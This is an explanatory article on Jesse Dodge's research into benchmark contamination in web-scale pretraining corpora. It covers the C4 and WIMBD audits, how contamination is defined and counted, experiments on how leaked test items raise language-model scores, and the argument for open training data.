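# Jesse Dodge on benchmark contamination in large pretraining corpora

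## Dodge's position and how test questions reach training data

Jesse Dodge is a computer scientist who studies language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2021 he has argued that the web text used to train these models contains questions from the benchmarks used to test them, and that test scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. This problem is usually called benchmark contamination, though some authors call it train-test overlap.

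Dodge finished a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in 2020 and worked from 2019 to 2025 at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. He has since moved to Meta. Much of his work concerns reproducibility, or whether others can repeat an experiment and get the same result. He created a checklist that authors complete when they submit papers to the main conferences in natural language processing (NLP), and later reviewed 10,405 of the responses with Ian Magnusson and Noah Smith. Authors claimed to release their code for only 46% of the submissions. Dodge also contributed to Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, and OLMo, a language model that Ai2 released together with its training data.

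Dodge argues that test sets leak into web-scale corpora, that these leaks make scores weaker evidence of a model's abilities, and that outsiders can check for leaks only if the developer publishes the training data. The evidence comes mostly from papers by teams. The two most important are *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of a corpus called C4 by Dodge, Sap and colleagues, and *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which presents a toolkit for searching very large corpora and has Dodge as its last author.

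### Why a test has to be unseen

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers that produces gibberish. In pretraining, its developers have it predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous body of text, called the pretraining corpus. After each guess, a training algorithm changes the numbers slightly to make the correct words more probable. Most of the text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies the raw material for most open corpora, including C4. Researchers at Google built C4 by filtering the archive's April 2019 snapshot down to about 156 billion words and punctuation marks of English, which is too much for anyone to read in full.

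A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring, which lets researchers compare models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe test items as a sample from a much larger set of possible ones. A list of a thousand arithmetic problems, for example, is used to estimate how a model would do on arithmetic problems in general, including those that nobody has written yet. The estimate is valid only if the items are new to the model. Otherwise a right answer may come from skill or from memory, and the score doesn't show which.

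*Language model developers should report* (2024) describes an early public example involving GPT-4. OpenAI reported state-of-the-art results on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and claimed no contamination. An outside test then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The pattern looks very much like memorisation, though ten problems is a small sample and the newer ones may have been harder. Settling the question would require searching the training data, which OpenAI has not released.

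Contamination can happen without anyone cheating. In *The First Data Contamination Workshop*, the workshop's organisers, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), describe it as happening "inadvertently" as corpora grow and crawlers collect pages without supervision. A companion paper, *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, by Sainz, García-Ferrero, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), cites the C4 audit and "What's In My Big Data?" as evidence that it has happened.

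### The 2024 keynote

Dodge gave a keynote at that workshop, known as CONDA, in August 2024. The abstract, printed in the workshop's proceedings, is the clearest statement of the position that Dodge wrote alone. Dodge begins by saying that the research community drove progress for decades, but that in the past couple of years industry has made significant advances "while purposely being closed about how". Dodge then promises to describe the types of contamination and how they appear in real corpora, and closes by arguing that "current evaluations have low construct validity" and that the field has no strong evaluations for the uses people care about.

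Construct validity is a term from psychology, where a construct is a quantity that no one can measure directly, such as intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, and to two requirements. Scores from different tests of the same ability should agree, and they should agree less with scores from tests of something else. For language models, Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score gives evidence for a claim about the ability in question.

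GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, is meant to measure the construct of multi-step mathematical reasoning. If a model has already met the problems with their solutions, its score partly reflects recall, and construct validity falls. Validity can also fall without any leak. In a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% require a specific output format, so a model that reasons well but gets the format wrong will score badly. Dodge's charge is therefore broader than contamination, and proof of contamination would establish only part of it. The same review independently supports the complaint about real uses, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

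Another keynote speaker that morning, Dieuwke Hupkes of Meta, was more cautious about what open data can achieve. Hupkes also noted that the training data of many leading models is inaccessible, but added that even with access to the corpus, contamination and its impact are "far from trivial to assess". The two views are compatible, since access to the data may be necessary to check for contamination but not sufficient.

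### The two routes

Dodge and colleagues describe two ways a benchmark can end up in a Common Crawl snapshot. Its makers may have built it from text already on the web, or someone may have uploaded it after it was created.

The IMDB and CNN/DailyMail benchmarks were built from existing text. IMDB consists of film reviews from the IMDB website, and the model has to judge whether each is positive or negative. CNN/DailyMail, a test of summarisation, consists of news articles from the two outlets. A crawler that visits the same sites picks up the same text. "Leak" is slightly misleading here, since the text was public before it was copied into the benchmarks. With CNN/DailyMail, the crawler may also get the answers, because the reference summaries come from the bullet-point highlights that the outlets published alongside their articles.

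Benchmark makers still reuse existing material. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources. The reviewers warn that such reuse makes it more likely that test items are already in pretraining data.

In the upload route, researchers post test files for convenience on sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code and data, and a later crawl can collect them. In the C4 audit, Dodge and his colleagues easily found on GitHub a large portion of the datasets in two well-known collections of language-understanding tests, GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) and its successor SuperGLUE. But when they searched the unfiltered snapshot behind C4 for phrases from each dataset and examined the matching documents by hand, they found no copies of the datasets.

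So the audit showed that test material could reach training data through uploads, but found none that had. That negative result covers only classification benchmarks (where the model picks from a few fixed answers), a selection of phrases and a single month's snapshot, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 drew on 41. Some of the GitHub copies may also have been uploaded after April 2019. Later work leaves little doubt that test material gets into training data somehow. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports exact duplicates in training data for half the problems in ZebraLogic, a reasoning benchmark.

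The routes call for different defences. Dodge and colleagues favour benchmarks to which people keep adding new items, because text an annotator has just written is less likely to be on the web already, and because developers collect pretraining data only occasionally. This addresses the existing-text route but doesn't stop someone from posting the items afterwards.

### What a model gains from a leaked item

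How much a leak reveals depends on which parts of the test item leaked. For example, in QNLI, one of the nine GLUE tasks, a model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Wang and colleagues started with questions that annotators had written about Wikipedia paragraphs. They paired each question with each sentence of its paragraph and discarded the pairs that had few words in common, so the wrong sentences that remain look plausible. The two answers are equally common, so guessing scores about 50%.

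In an invented item of this kind, the question is "When did the bridge open to traffic?" and the sentence is "The bridge opened to traffic in March 1932, eight years after work began on the foundations." The correct answer, called the label, is yes.

Suppose the corpus contains only the sentence, which is quite likely because Wikipedia is one of the largest sources of text in C4. This is input contamination, in which the test question or passage is in the training data but its answer is not. The model has been trained on the sentence's wording and may have learned the date, but it has not been trained on the question or on deciding whether one text answers another.

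If the corpus contains the question and the sentence together without the label, the model has been trained on the full test input. The pairing may also hint at the label, because a sentence that directly follows a question on an ordinary web page usually answers it. A leaked copy of QNLI without its labels would not give this hint, because it would also pair the same question with sentences that don't answer it.

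Opinions differ on how much input contamination matters. Dodge and colleagues consider it generally harmless for the training examples of a classification task to appear in the corpus without labels, and they note that other researchers recommend extra pretraining on such text. They are more concerned about contamination in zero-shot and few-shot tests, where the model gets no worked examples, or only a handful, before answering. Such a test should show how a model handles an unfamiliar task, but a model that has already seen the inputs is more familiar with the task than someone reading the score would assume.

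When the label appears beside the pair, the contamination is input-and-label, and the model can produce "yes" without comparing the sentence with the question. Dodge and colleagues consider the test set unsuitable for evaluating the model in this case, because the training and test data are no longer validly separated. GLUE partly avoids this problem by keeping the test labels private for four of its nine tasks, not including QNLI. Those labels have never been public, so a crawler cannot collect them, and developers have to upload their model's answers to a website for scoring.

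Labels get into training data more easily when the answer is ordinary prose. In summarisation, the label is the reference summary, and a model that has seen it can learn to copy it instead of summarising. LAMA tests factual knowledge by having the model fill in a word removed from a sentence. Any web page that contains the full sentence gives away the answer, even if the page has no connection to LAMA.

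To count leaks, researchers also have to decide what counts as finding a test item in a corpus. Dodge and colleagues looked for exact matches, ignoring capitals and punctuation, so a page that changes the last word of the bridge sentence would not match. The GPT-3 team had used n-gram overlap, which looks for shared runs of n consecutive words, with n between 8 and 13. This would catch the bridge sentence with a new ending, though it can also flag two unrelated texts that quote the same line. Neither method would catch "Cars could first cross in the spring of 1932", which is close to a semantic duplicate, a training text that means the same as a test item but uses different words.

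Developers rely on this kind of matching for decontamination, which means removing test examples from the training data or dropping the affected tests from an evaluation. Decontamination can fail, as it did with GPT-3, whose developers discovered only after training that a bug in their filter had let some test material through. Retraining would have cost too much, so they kept the model and tried to estimate how much the leaked items had affected its scores.

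## What the C4 and WIMBD audits counted

The two audits that Dodge worked on counted different things, so they can both be right even though they give very different figures for the same benchmark in the same corpus. The C4 audit found that C4 contained 53.6% of the test sentences in QNLI, a benchmark that pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. "What's In My Big Data?" (WIMBD) gives a figure of about 0.1% for QNLI in C4.

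### Exact matches in C4

Dodge and colleagues searched the filtered English version of C4 for exact matches to pieces of benchmark items. This version holds 365 million documents, each the text of one web page. One item in LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, reads "Dante was born in Florence" once the missing word is filled in. A page with "Dante, who was born in Florence" would not match, although it states the same fact.

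The team counted target texts (the answers a model is supposed to produce) separately from inputs. The highest rate was for TIFU, a summarisation benchmark made from posts on a Reddit forum where people confess their mistakes. In TIFU-short, where the target is the post's title, 24.88% of the targets were in C4 (19,843 of 79,740). In TIFU-long, where the target is the poster's longer summary, the rate was 1.87%. Length probably explains much of the gap, because a short title can easily occur elsewhere by chance and a longer text has more places where a copy can differ.

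C4 contains 15.49% of the summaries (1,756 of 11,334) from XSum, a set of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. Chance is unlikely to explain these matches. One summary reports that Peterborough United had signed the forward Danny Lloyd on a free transfer from Stockport. Two writers are unlikely to word that identically, so the crawler had almost certainly picked up the BBC article or a copy of it. The rates for the other targets were lower, at 4.6% for T-REx and 5.7% for Google-RE, the two parts of LAMA that the team checked, and 3.72% for WikiBio, in which a model writes biographical text from a table of facts.

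QNLI has both the highest and the lowest rate among the inputs. C4 contains 53.6% of its sentences but only 1.8% of its questions. All the other inputs fell between 2% and 19%. Annotators wrote QNLI's questions for the benchmark but not its sentences, so the gap is good evidence for the audit's argument that text written by annotators for a benchmark is less likely to be in a web corpus.

An input match doesn't prove that anyone leaked the benchmark. In CoLA, for example, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and 14.4% of the test sentences (153 of 1,063) are in C4. The team read the matches and found that most were grammatical. A copy of the test file would have included the ungrammatical sentences too, so most of the matches are probably sentences that people wrote independently of the benchmark.

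Some figures from an April 2021 draft of the audit, *Documenting the English Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus*, still circulate. The draft covers only five test sets and gives 3.3% for Google-RE, compared with 5.7% in the published version. It also gives 1.1% for the reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail. The published table omits CNN/DailyMail and adds XSum, TIFU and most of GLUE, so anyone who relies on the draft will see lower leakage rates for summaries than the published version reports.

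### The search for labelled copies

The audit's search for copies of GLUE and SuperGLUE matters because finding a classification benchmark's input in a corpus does not show whether the label leaked too. Dodge and colleagues found no copies in the unfiltered Common Crawl snapshot and concluded that it contained no standard classification benchmark together with its labels. The English part of that snapshot alone has 1.4 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks), about nine times as many as C4.

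Searching the unfiltered text made this a stricter check, because C4's filters could have removed a labelled test file that was in the crawl. The filters delete lines that don't end in a punctuation mark, and a row in a test file often ends in a label such as 0 or 1. The result is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, in which researchers upload a test, a crawler collects it and the model learns the answers.

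In newer counts, contamination can vary widely from one crawl to the next. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public web page, tracks how much benchmark text appears in open corpora. It lists 0.7% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, as contaminated in one 2025 Common Crawl release and 74.2% in the next release listed. A single page containing most of the test set could cause such a jump. For question-answering benchmarks, the system's guidelines call for checking the question field, so the figure doesn't show whether the solutions were also in the crawl.

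### How WIMBD counts and searches

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of audit from one corpus to ten. Their toolkit has two basic functions, counting and searching, and they used it to process more than 35 terabytes of data on a single large machine.

The toolkit counts by splitting a corpus into chunks, running the same simple function on each chunk and adding up the results. The function might record the length of each document or the website it came from. This works as long as the list of possible values fits in memory. Finding duplicate documents is harder because the program has to store every text it has read, which for C4 would take more than 800 gigabytes. To save memory, the toolkit converts each text into a short code, called a hash, and counts the codes. This is a little less accurate, because two different texts occasionally get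 the same code. The team used this method to find that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus made to reproduce the training data of Meta's LLaMA model, are duplicates.

The search function uses Elasticsearch, a search engine that stores a list of the documents containing each word. A researcher can then find all documents that contain a certain phrase, or several phrases together, without scanning the whole corpus again.

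To test for contamination, Elazar and colleagues started with PromptSource, a collection of prompts for 279 datasets. They dropped the datasets that they couldn't download automatically, those without a test set and those whose items have only one input, which left 82. They then searched four corpora (C4, RedPajama, The Pile and OSCAR) for each test item, and counted it as contaminated if any single document contained all of its inputs. They reported the percentage of each test set that was contaminated in each corpus.

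In RTE, one of the GLUE tasks, a model reads a short passage and a claim and decides whether the passage implies the claim. An RTE item counts as contaminated if the passage and the claim appear in the same document, in either order and at any distance. Elazar and colleagues ignored labels because they are not always available and come in different forms. For example, the same RTE label may be a word such as "entailment" or a number.

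They required two inputs to reduce false alarms. A sentence from a film review can appear on a web page for many reasons, but when a page contains both inputs of a test item, they are more likely to have come from the benchmark. This method can't cover benchmarks with only one input, such as CoLA.

### What WIMBD found

RedPajama had the most contamination. It contains every test item in COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and 67.47% of those in RTE. C4 contains only 0.60% of the COPA items and 0.20% of the RTE items. GitHub is one possible source of the difference, since RedPajama includes files from there and Dodge and colleagues had found test files for both benchmarks on the site. But The Pile also includes GitHub files and has very little of either test, so GitHub can't fully explain the difference.

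C4 also contains 64.43% of WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and 29.30% of WSC273, a set of 273 puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. WiC's sentences come from dictionaries and similar resources, and a dictionary page often lists several example sentences for a word. Both sentences of a WiC item can therefore appear on one page that has nothing to do with the benchmark. This overlap may still matter when testing a model, because a dictionary groups its examples by meaning and so may reveal the answer.

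Contamination depends heavily on which sources a corpus's makers include. The Pile contains 45.49% of AESLC, a benchmark for writing email subject lines, whereas RedPajama contains 0.10%. AESLC's makers drew on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and The Pile includes a collection of the same emails.

Most benchmarks did much better, with 67 of the 82 datasets staying below 5% in all four corpora. Elazar and colleagues describe these 67 as not appearing in the corpora, which is a little generous, since only 19 have a rate of 0.00% in all four. One of the 19 is WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles in the style of WSC273. The Infini-gram mini page also lists it at zero for all eight corpora there, including six crawls from 2025. The 15 datasets that reached 5% include only 11 different tests, because some are repeated. RTE, for instance, is listed under both GLUE and SuperGLUE.

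Summarizing these findings, Elazar and colleagues write that the presence of benchmarks like GLUE and SuperGLUE in various corpora makes them "unusable for fair model evaluation". Taken literally, this goes beyond their own numbers. Of the six GLUE tasks they tested, only RTE and STS-B reach 5% contamination in any corpus, and two SuperGLUE tasks, MultiRC and ReCoRD, have 0% contamination in all four corpora. The damage also depends on which corpus a model was trained on. COPA is a bad test for a model trained on RedPajama, but its 0.60% contamination in C4 is little reason to distrust the COPA score of T5, which Google trained on C4.

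The first version of *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) says more narrowly that the benchmarks can't be used to fairly evaluate "models trained on them", where "them" means the affected corpora. This wording fits the evidence better, and so does the advice in both versions to leave out contaminated test sets when evaluating a model trained on an existing corpus.

In the C4 audit, Dodge and colleagues called a test set unsuitable when its labels were in the training data, and the WIMBD team didn't check for labels. This hardly matters for COPA in RedPajama, since a corpus that contains every test item probably contains a copy of the whole file, which may well include the answers. But for a test set with only 5% or 10% of its items in the corpus, "unusable" is a strong word for what the team measured.

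### One corpus, two definitions

Because both teams searched C4, their results for the same benchmark can be compared directly.

| Benchmark | Single fields found in C4 (Dodge and colleagues) | All inputs found in one C4 document (Elazar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI | sentences 53.6%, questions 1.8% | about 0.1% |
| RTE | first texts 6.0%, second texts 10.8% | 0.20% |
| STS-B | first sentences 18.3%, second sentences 18.6% | 3.48% |
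| XSum | summaries 15.49% | 2.13% |

WIMBD's figure for QNLI is approximate because the paper's table lists it twice, at 0.13% and 0.09%. Only five to seven of the 5,463 test items have their question and sentence together in one document. The C4 audit counted the two separately and found matches for 2,931 sentences and 97 questions.

Some of this gap follows from the definitions. A document can contain both halves of an item only if each half is in the corpus, so the rate for pairs can't be higher than the rate for the rarer half. For QNLI, that limit is 1.8%. The actual rate is far lower, so most of the matching questions are on pages without their sentences. They may be common questions that people also ask elsewhere.

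The high rates for QNLI and RTE in the C4 audit mostly reflect ordinary web text that the benchmarks share with the corpus, and there is little sign that the benchmarks themselves leaked into C4. The WIMBD figure is more useful for judging whether a model was trained on the test, while the C4 audit's higher figures matter more for judging whether the passages are new to the model, for instance in a test of how well it reads unfamiliar text.

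For XSum, by contrast, the C4 audit counted answers. A model that has trained on the summary has seen the text it is supposed to produce, whether or not the article was on the same page. Elazar and colleagues don't say which XSum fields they treated as inputs, but they probably required the article and the summary together. An exact match for a whole article is a strict requirement, since C4's filters may have removed a subheading or a caption from the middle of it. Their 2.13% therefore probably understates how many XSum answers are in C4, and the C4 audit's 15.49% is the better guide.

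### Why the upper bound is not a ceiling on contamination

Elazar and colleagues describe their rate as an upper bound on exact-match contamination, meaning that the true number of items copied word for word may be lower than their count but not higher. Their search accepts any document that contains all the inputs, even if the inputs are unrelated and thousands of words apart. The longest document in RedPajama is an encyclopedia of more than 28 million tokens, and two short sentences could easily both occur in it by coincidence. In slides for a talk at IBM, Elazar (2024) calls the test a "proxy (and upper bound)".

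The bound applies only to exact copies. Someone who discusses a test question online may shorten, translate or paraphrase it, and neither audit would count the result. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore small changes in wording that a model could still exploit. Finding semantic duplicates requires comparing meaning, as *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* does. Total contamination, including reworded copies, could therefore be higher than WIMBD's upper bound.

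## Whether leaked test data raises benchmark scores

Neither audit involved training or scoring a model, and a count of leaked items alone doesn't show that any model answered more questions correctly because of them. A test question may appear only once among the hundreds of billions of words a model is trained on, and the model may retain nothing useful from it. Researchers have measured the effect by comparing existing models' scores on leaked and unleaked questions, and by training models that differ only in whether their data includes the test.

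### Comparing leaked and clean questions

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes how OpenAI used the comparison method after the filtering bug discussed earlier. For each benchmark, the team made a "clean" version by removing roughly every question that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. They then compared GPT-3's score on the clean version with its score on the whole benchmark.

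Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 100 questions have leaked, and a model correctly answers 36 of the leaked questions and 30 of the other 60. It scores 66% on the full benchmark and 50% on the clean questions, so the estimated gain from contamination is 16 points.

The GPT-3 team flagged more than half the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks as possibly leaked, but most scores barely changed when those questions were removed. One reason was that many of the matches did not reveal the answers. In three reading-comprehension tests, the team flagged over 90% of the examples, but every match they inspected contained only the passage, without the question and answer. They put an asterisk on the results for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and Winograd, a set of pronoun puzzles. Without the flagged questions, the score was 3 points lower on PIQA and 2.6% lower on Winograd. They also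 withheld results on five language-modelling benchmarks that were almost entirely in the training data.

The weakness of this method is that leaked questions may be easier or harder than the rest. On PIQA, a model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, although it had much less capacity to memorise, so the team suspected that the leaked questions were easier. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed in simulations that the comparison can also hide some of the inflation when the leaked questions are harder, because removing them leaves an easier test. The paper proposes that developers plant a few test items in the training data at known rates and use these to estimate how much the model has memorised.

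Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, argued that earlier analyses, including GPT-3's, had probably underestimated the effect because their matching rules were too strict. They made the same subtraction for 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from Meta's Llama 1 family and three from Pythia, an open family trained on The Pile. Of the four overlap measures they tried, the most reliable was usually the length of the longest single run of text that a question shared with the training data. When they lowered the minimum run from ten tokens to eight, the share of PIQA questions with some overlap rose from 33.8% to 67.9%, and the estimated gain for the largest Llama model also rose.

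For that model, the estimated gain was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 on HumanEval, a programming test. It was at least 10 points on three other benchmarks. The largest gains for the Pythia models were only about 8 points. On COPA, SIQA and DM Contest, the team found no significant gain for any model, even though up to about half of COPA and SIQA overlapped with the training data.

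The WIMBD audit found every COPA item in RedPajama. If the Llama data that RedPajama imitates was similar, even a complete leak may have had no measurable effect. Llama already did well on COPA, so it had little room to improve.

The large estimates are probably too high. For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the clearest gain, which can mistake easy questions for leaked ones. They acknowledge this risk for poorly chosen measures and describe their whole analysis as correlational. Retraining the model without the leaked questions would be a stronger test, but it is expensive.

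### Training models with and without the test

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) tested how leaked test data affects translation scores. Each test item has a source sentence and a reference translation, which serves as the label. They first removed existing overlaps between the training and test data, then continued training copies of the same models with and without leaked items. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the reference. When the source and translation leaked together, scores rose by up to 30 points for a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) and by about 9 for one with 1 billion. Most of the increase came from memorization, since the gains were up to 26 points smaller on the following year's test, which had not leaked.

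When only the source or only the translation leaked, the gains were small and inconsistent. This supports the view in the C4 audit that labelled copies do the most damage. It also suggests that an answer without its question, such as an XSum summary on a page without the article, may do less harm than the audit's counts imply, although leakage may affect summarisation differently from translation.

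How much leaked test questions raise a score depends heavily on how much other text the model is trained on. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on that budget. It scored 52% on multiple-choice questions it had never seen, 68% on questions that appeared four times in its training data, and 95% on questions that appeared 144 times. But when they trained a much smaller model on 15 times as many tokens per parameter, 12 copies of a question had no detectable effect.

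They also inserted four copies of several benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B. Its scores immediately rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. Many recent models train on more than ten times the Chinchilla budget, so the effect of an isolated leak may well fade.

This result may be too reassuring, because all the copies appeared at one point in training. Developers usually shuffle their data, which spreads duplicates out. Bordt and colleagues and Kocyigit and colleagues both found that copies spread through training have the most lasting effect. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that were identical except that one had test questions scattered through its training data. In a model with 8 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three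 benchmarks. The effect was weaker with 500 billion tokens, and the model mostly did no better on questions that had not leaked.

Even deliberate contamination seems to raise scores only so much. The *Gaperon* (2025) project, which built English and French models, mixed benchmark questions into the final training of an 8-billion-parameter model. This raised the model's average score to the level of the leading models it was compared with, but not far beyond.

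### When the model has to write out the solution

Weak memorization can be enough on a multiple-choice test, because the model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. A written solution has to stay correct from beginning to end. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied written solutions in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using MATH, whose test set has 5,000 competition problems. They trained models from scratch on web text mixed with between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, and the models trained without leaked copies solved almost none of the problems.

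A single leaked copy of the test data clearly reduced the models' loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted curves of the form L = E + kC^(−α), where L is the loss on the test solutions, C is the computing power used in training, and k and α are fitted constants. E is the loss that a model would approach with unlimited computing power. Without leaks, E was 3.594, and almost every model trained with one copy had a lower loss than that. The researchers conclude that, if the curve holds indefinitely, one copy can reduce loss more than unlimited computing power can without leaks.

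That conclusion is about loss, however, and one copy barely raised the number of problems the models solved. Scores stayed near the baseline up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100. They fell back to the baseline when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics.

Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. Models without leaks became better at predicting MATH solutions as training continued, while heavily contaminated ones became worse because the copies made up a smaller share of what they had seen. The team also fine-tuned the models by training them further on MATH's separate training problems. Loss on the test then fell for models with fewer than 10 copies and rose for those with more, apparently because the heavily contaminated models were forgetting solutions they had memorised.

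Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test data, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

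Long solutions are especially hard to recite from memory because a model can make a mistake at any token. With a 99% chance of getting each token right, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. In the largest model with 316 copies, the same change in temperature cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on those of 400.

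In practice, the risk of a mistake at each token falls as the model recites more of a solution. Schaeffer and colleagues model the loss at token t as E + A·t^(−α). If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the risk falls so quickly that the model has a reasonable chance of reciting a solution of any length. This happened only with heavy contamination. The exact thresholds may not hold for large models, which can also solve some of the problems by reasoning.

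Rewording test questions doesn't always remove the benefit of a leak. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, fine-tuned two larger models on four-option programming tasks whose answers depended on an arbitrary fact that no one could work out from the question. Models without the fact scored at chance (25%), and models with it scored between 28% and 36%. The advantage was almost the same when Singh paraphrased the questions. A short fact is probably easier to reuse in a new setting than a long memorised solution.

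### Reworded test items in Olmo 3

The audits' exact matching could not find reworded items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* describes a search for them in the training data of Olmo 3, a recent model in Ai2's open series. The team converted each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for texts with similar content. They searched all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. For each test item, they took the closest matches and had another language model judge which were semantic duplicates. A training text counted as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item, even if the training text posed a more general problem.

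By this definition, every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of those in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems. The best standard decontamination method removed only 6.5% of these duplicates.

The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the corpus is another function that does the same thing. Any large collection of Python code will contain several such functions, and a human programmer would have seen them too. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about tests of factual knowledge, since a model can learn a fact only if its training data contains it.

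The search also found the exact ZebraLogic copies mentioned earlier. They were in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a late training stage that rewards the model for good answers. The copies covered at least 49.5% of the benchmark's logic puzzles, and at least 70% of those on grids of 4×4 or larger. Olmo 3's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during this stage, and the researchers think the copies are the likely cause. Even if the copies caused the whole gain, they added only 4.5 points. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

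To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of each benchmark, with worked answers from a stronger model. They then tested the fine-tuned model on both halves, and on a related benchmark as a control. The table gives accuracy in percent. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, it includes only one of several kinds of rewording.

| Benchmark | Before | After, half with duplicates | After, other half | Control, before and after |
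|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | TrueDetective: 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3, 67.0 |

The largest gain was 22 points on MuSR, and it extended to mysteries that had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. The researchers call this shallow generalisation because Olmo 3 got better at MuSR's type of puzzle but not at TrueDetective, a related benchmark. The evidence that it is shallow is weak, since the model scored close to chance on TrueDetective both before and after fine-tuning. MBPP doesn't fit the pattern, because HumanEval scores rose by more than MBPP scores, which looks like a real improvement in programming.

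The MuSR duplicates were also synthetic. The team had found none in the data they searched, so they generated new stories from the logical outlines of the originals. In a more realistic test, they mixed 500 of these stories into a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, and three models gained 10 to 11 points on the half without duplicates. The team based the number of copies per item on what they had found for MBPP. The experiment therefore shows that reworded copies could raise a MuSR score, but there is no evidence that they raised Olmo 3's actual score.

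### Problems that had no answer to leak

All these experiments use tests with known answers. Contamination can't explain a correct answer that no one had found before. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The training data probably included earlier work on the problem, as a mathematician's reading would, but it could not have included the disproof.

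*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* likewise warns readers not to take its findings as "debunking" what language models can do. But a model that can solve open problems may also have memorised the answers to old tests, so a new proof doesn't show that its benchmark scores are accurate.

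## The argument that outsiders need open data to check

Researchers who built a test for a language system used to supply the training examples as well, so anyone could compare the two. Now a model's developer chooses the training data and often keeps it private, so only the developer can compare it with the tests, which benchmark makers usually publish. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the confusion about contamination to this separation between those who control the training data and those who make the tests.

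Readers can judge from a benchmark score how a model handles new questions only if they know how much of the test was in its training data. The direct way to find out is to search that data, so outsiders need either access to it or the developer's account of what it contains. Dodge wants access, while Zhang and colleagues would accept either, provided developers publish overlap figures for the public tests on which they report scores.

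Outsiders have some ways to check for contamination without open data. Someone who writes a test after a model's training ends knows that the test was not in the training data, and some researchers try to infer overlap from the model's behaviour.

### Publishing the data and making it searchable

When Dodge and colleagues audited C4, Google had published the scripts for making the corpus, but running them cost thousands of dollars. The team argued that science is reproducible only when data is "broadly accessible", and put C4 online for anyone to download. They also released the unfiltered English text so that others could see what the filters had removed. The release included a search page, which the team planned to run only until the end of 2021.

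Few people can do much with a corpus of this size unless they can search it. According to *What's In My Big Data?*, it would be unclear where to start even if OpenAI or Google shared their training data. The WIMBD toolkit was a response to that problem.

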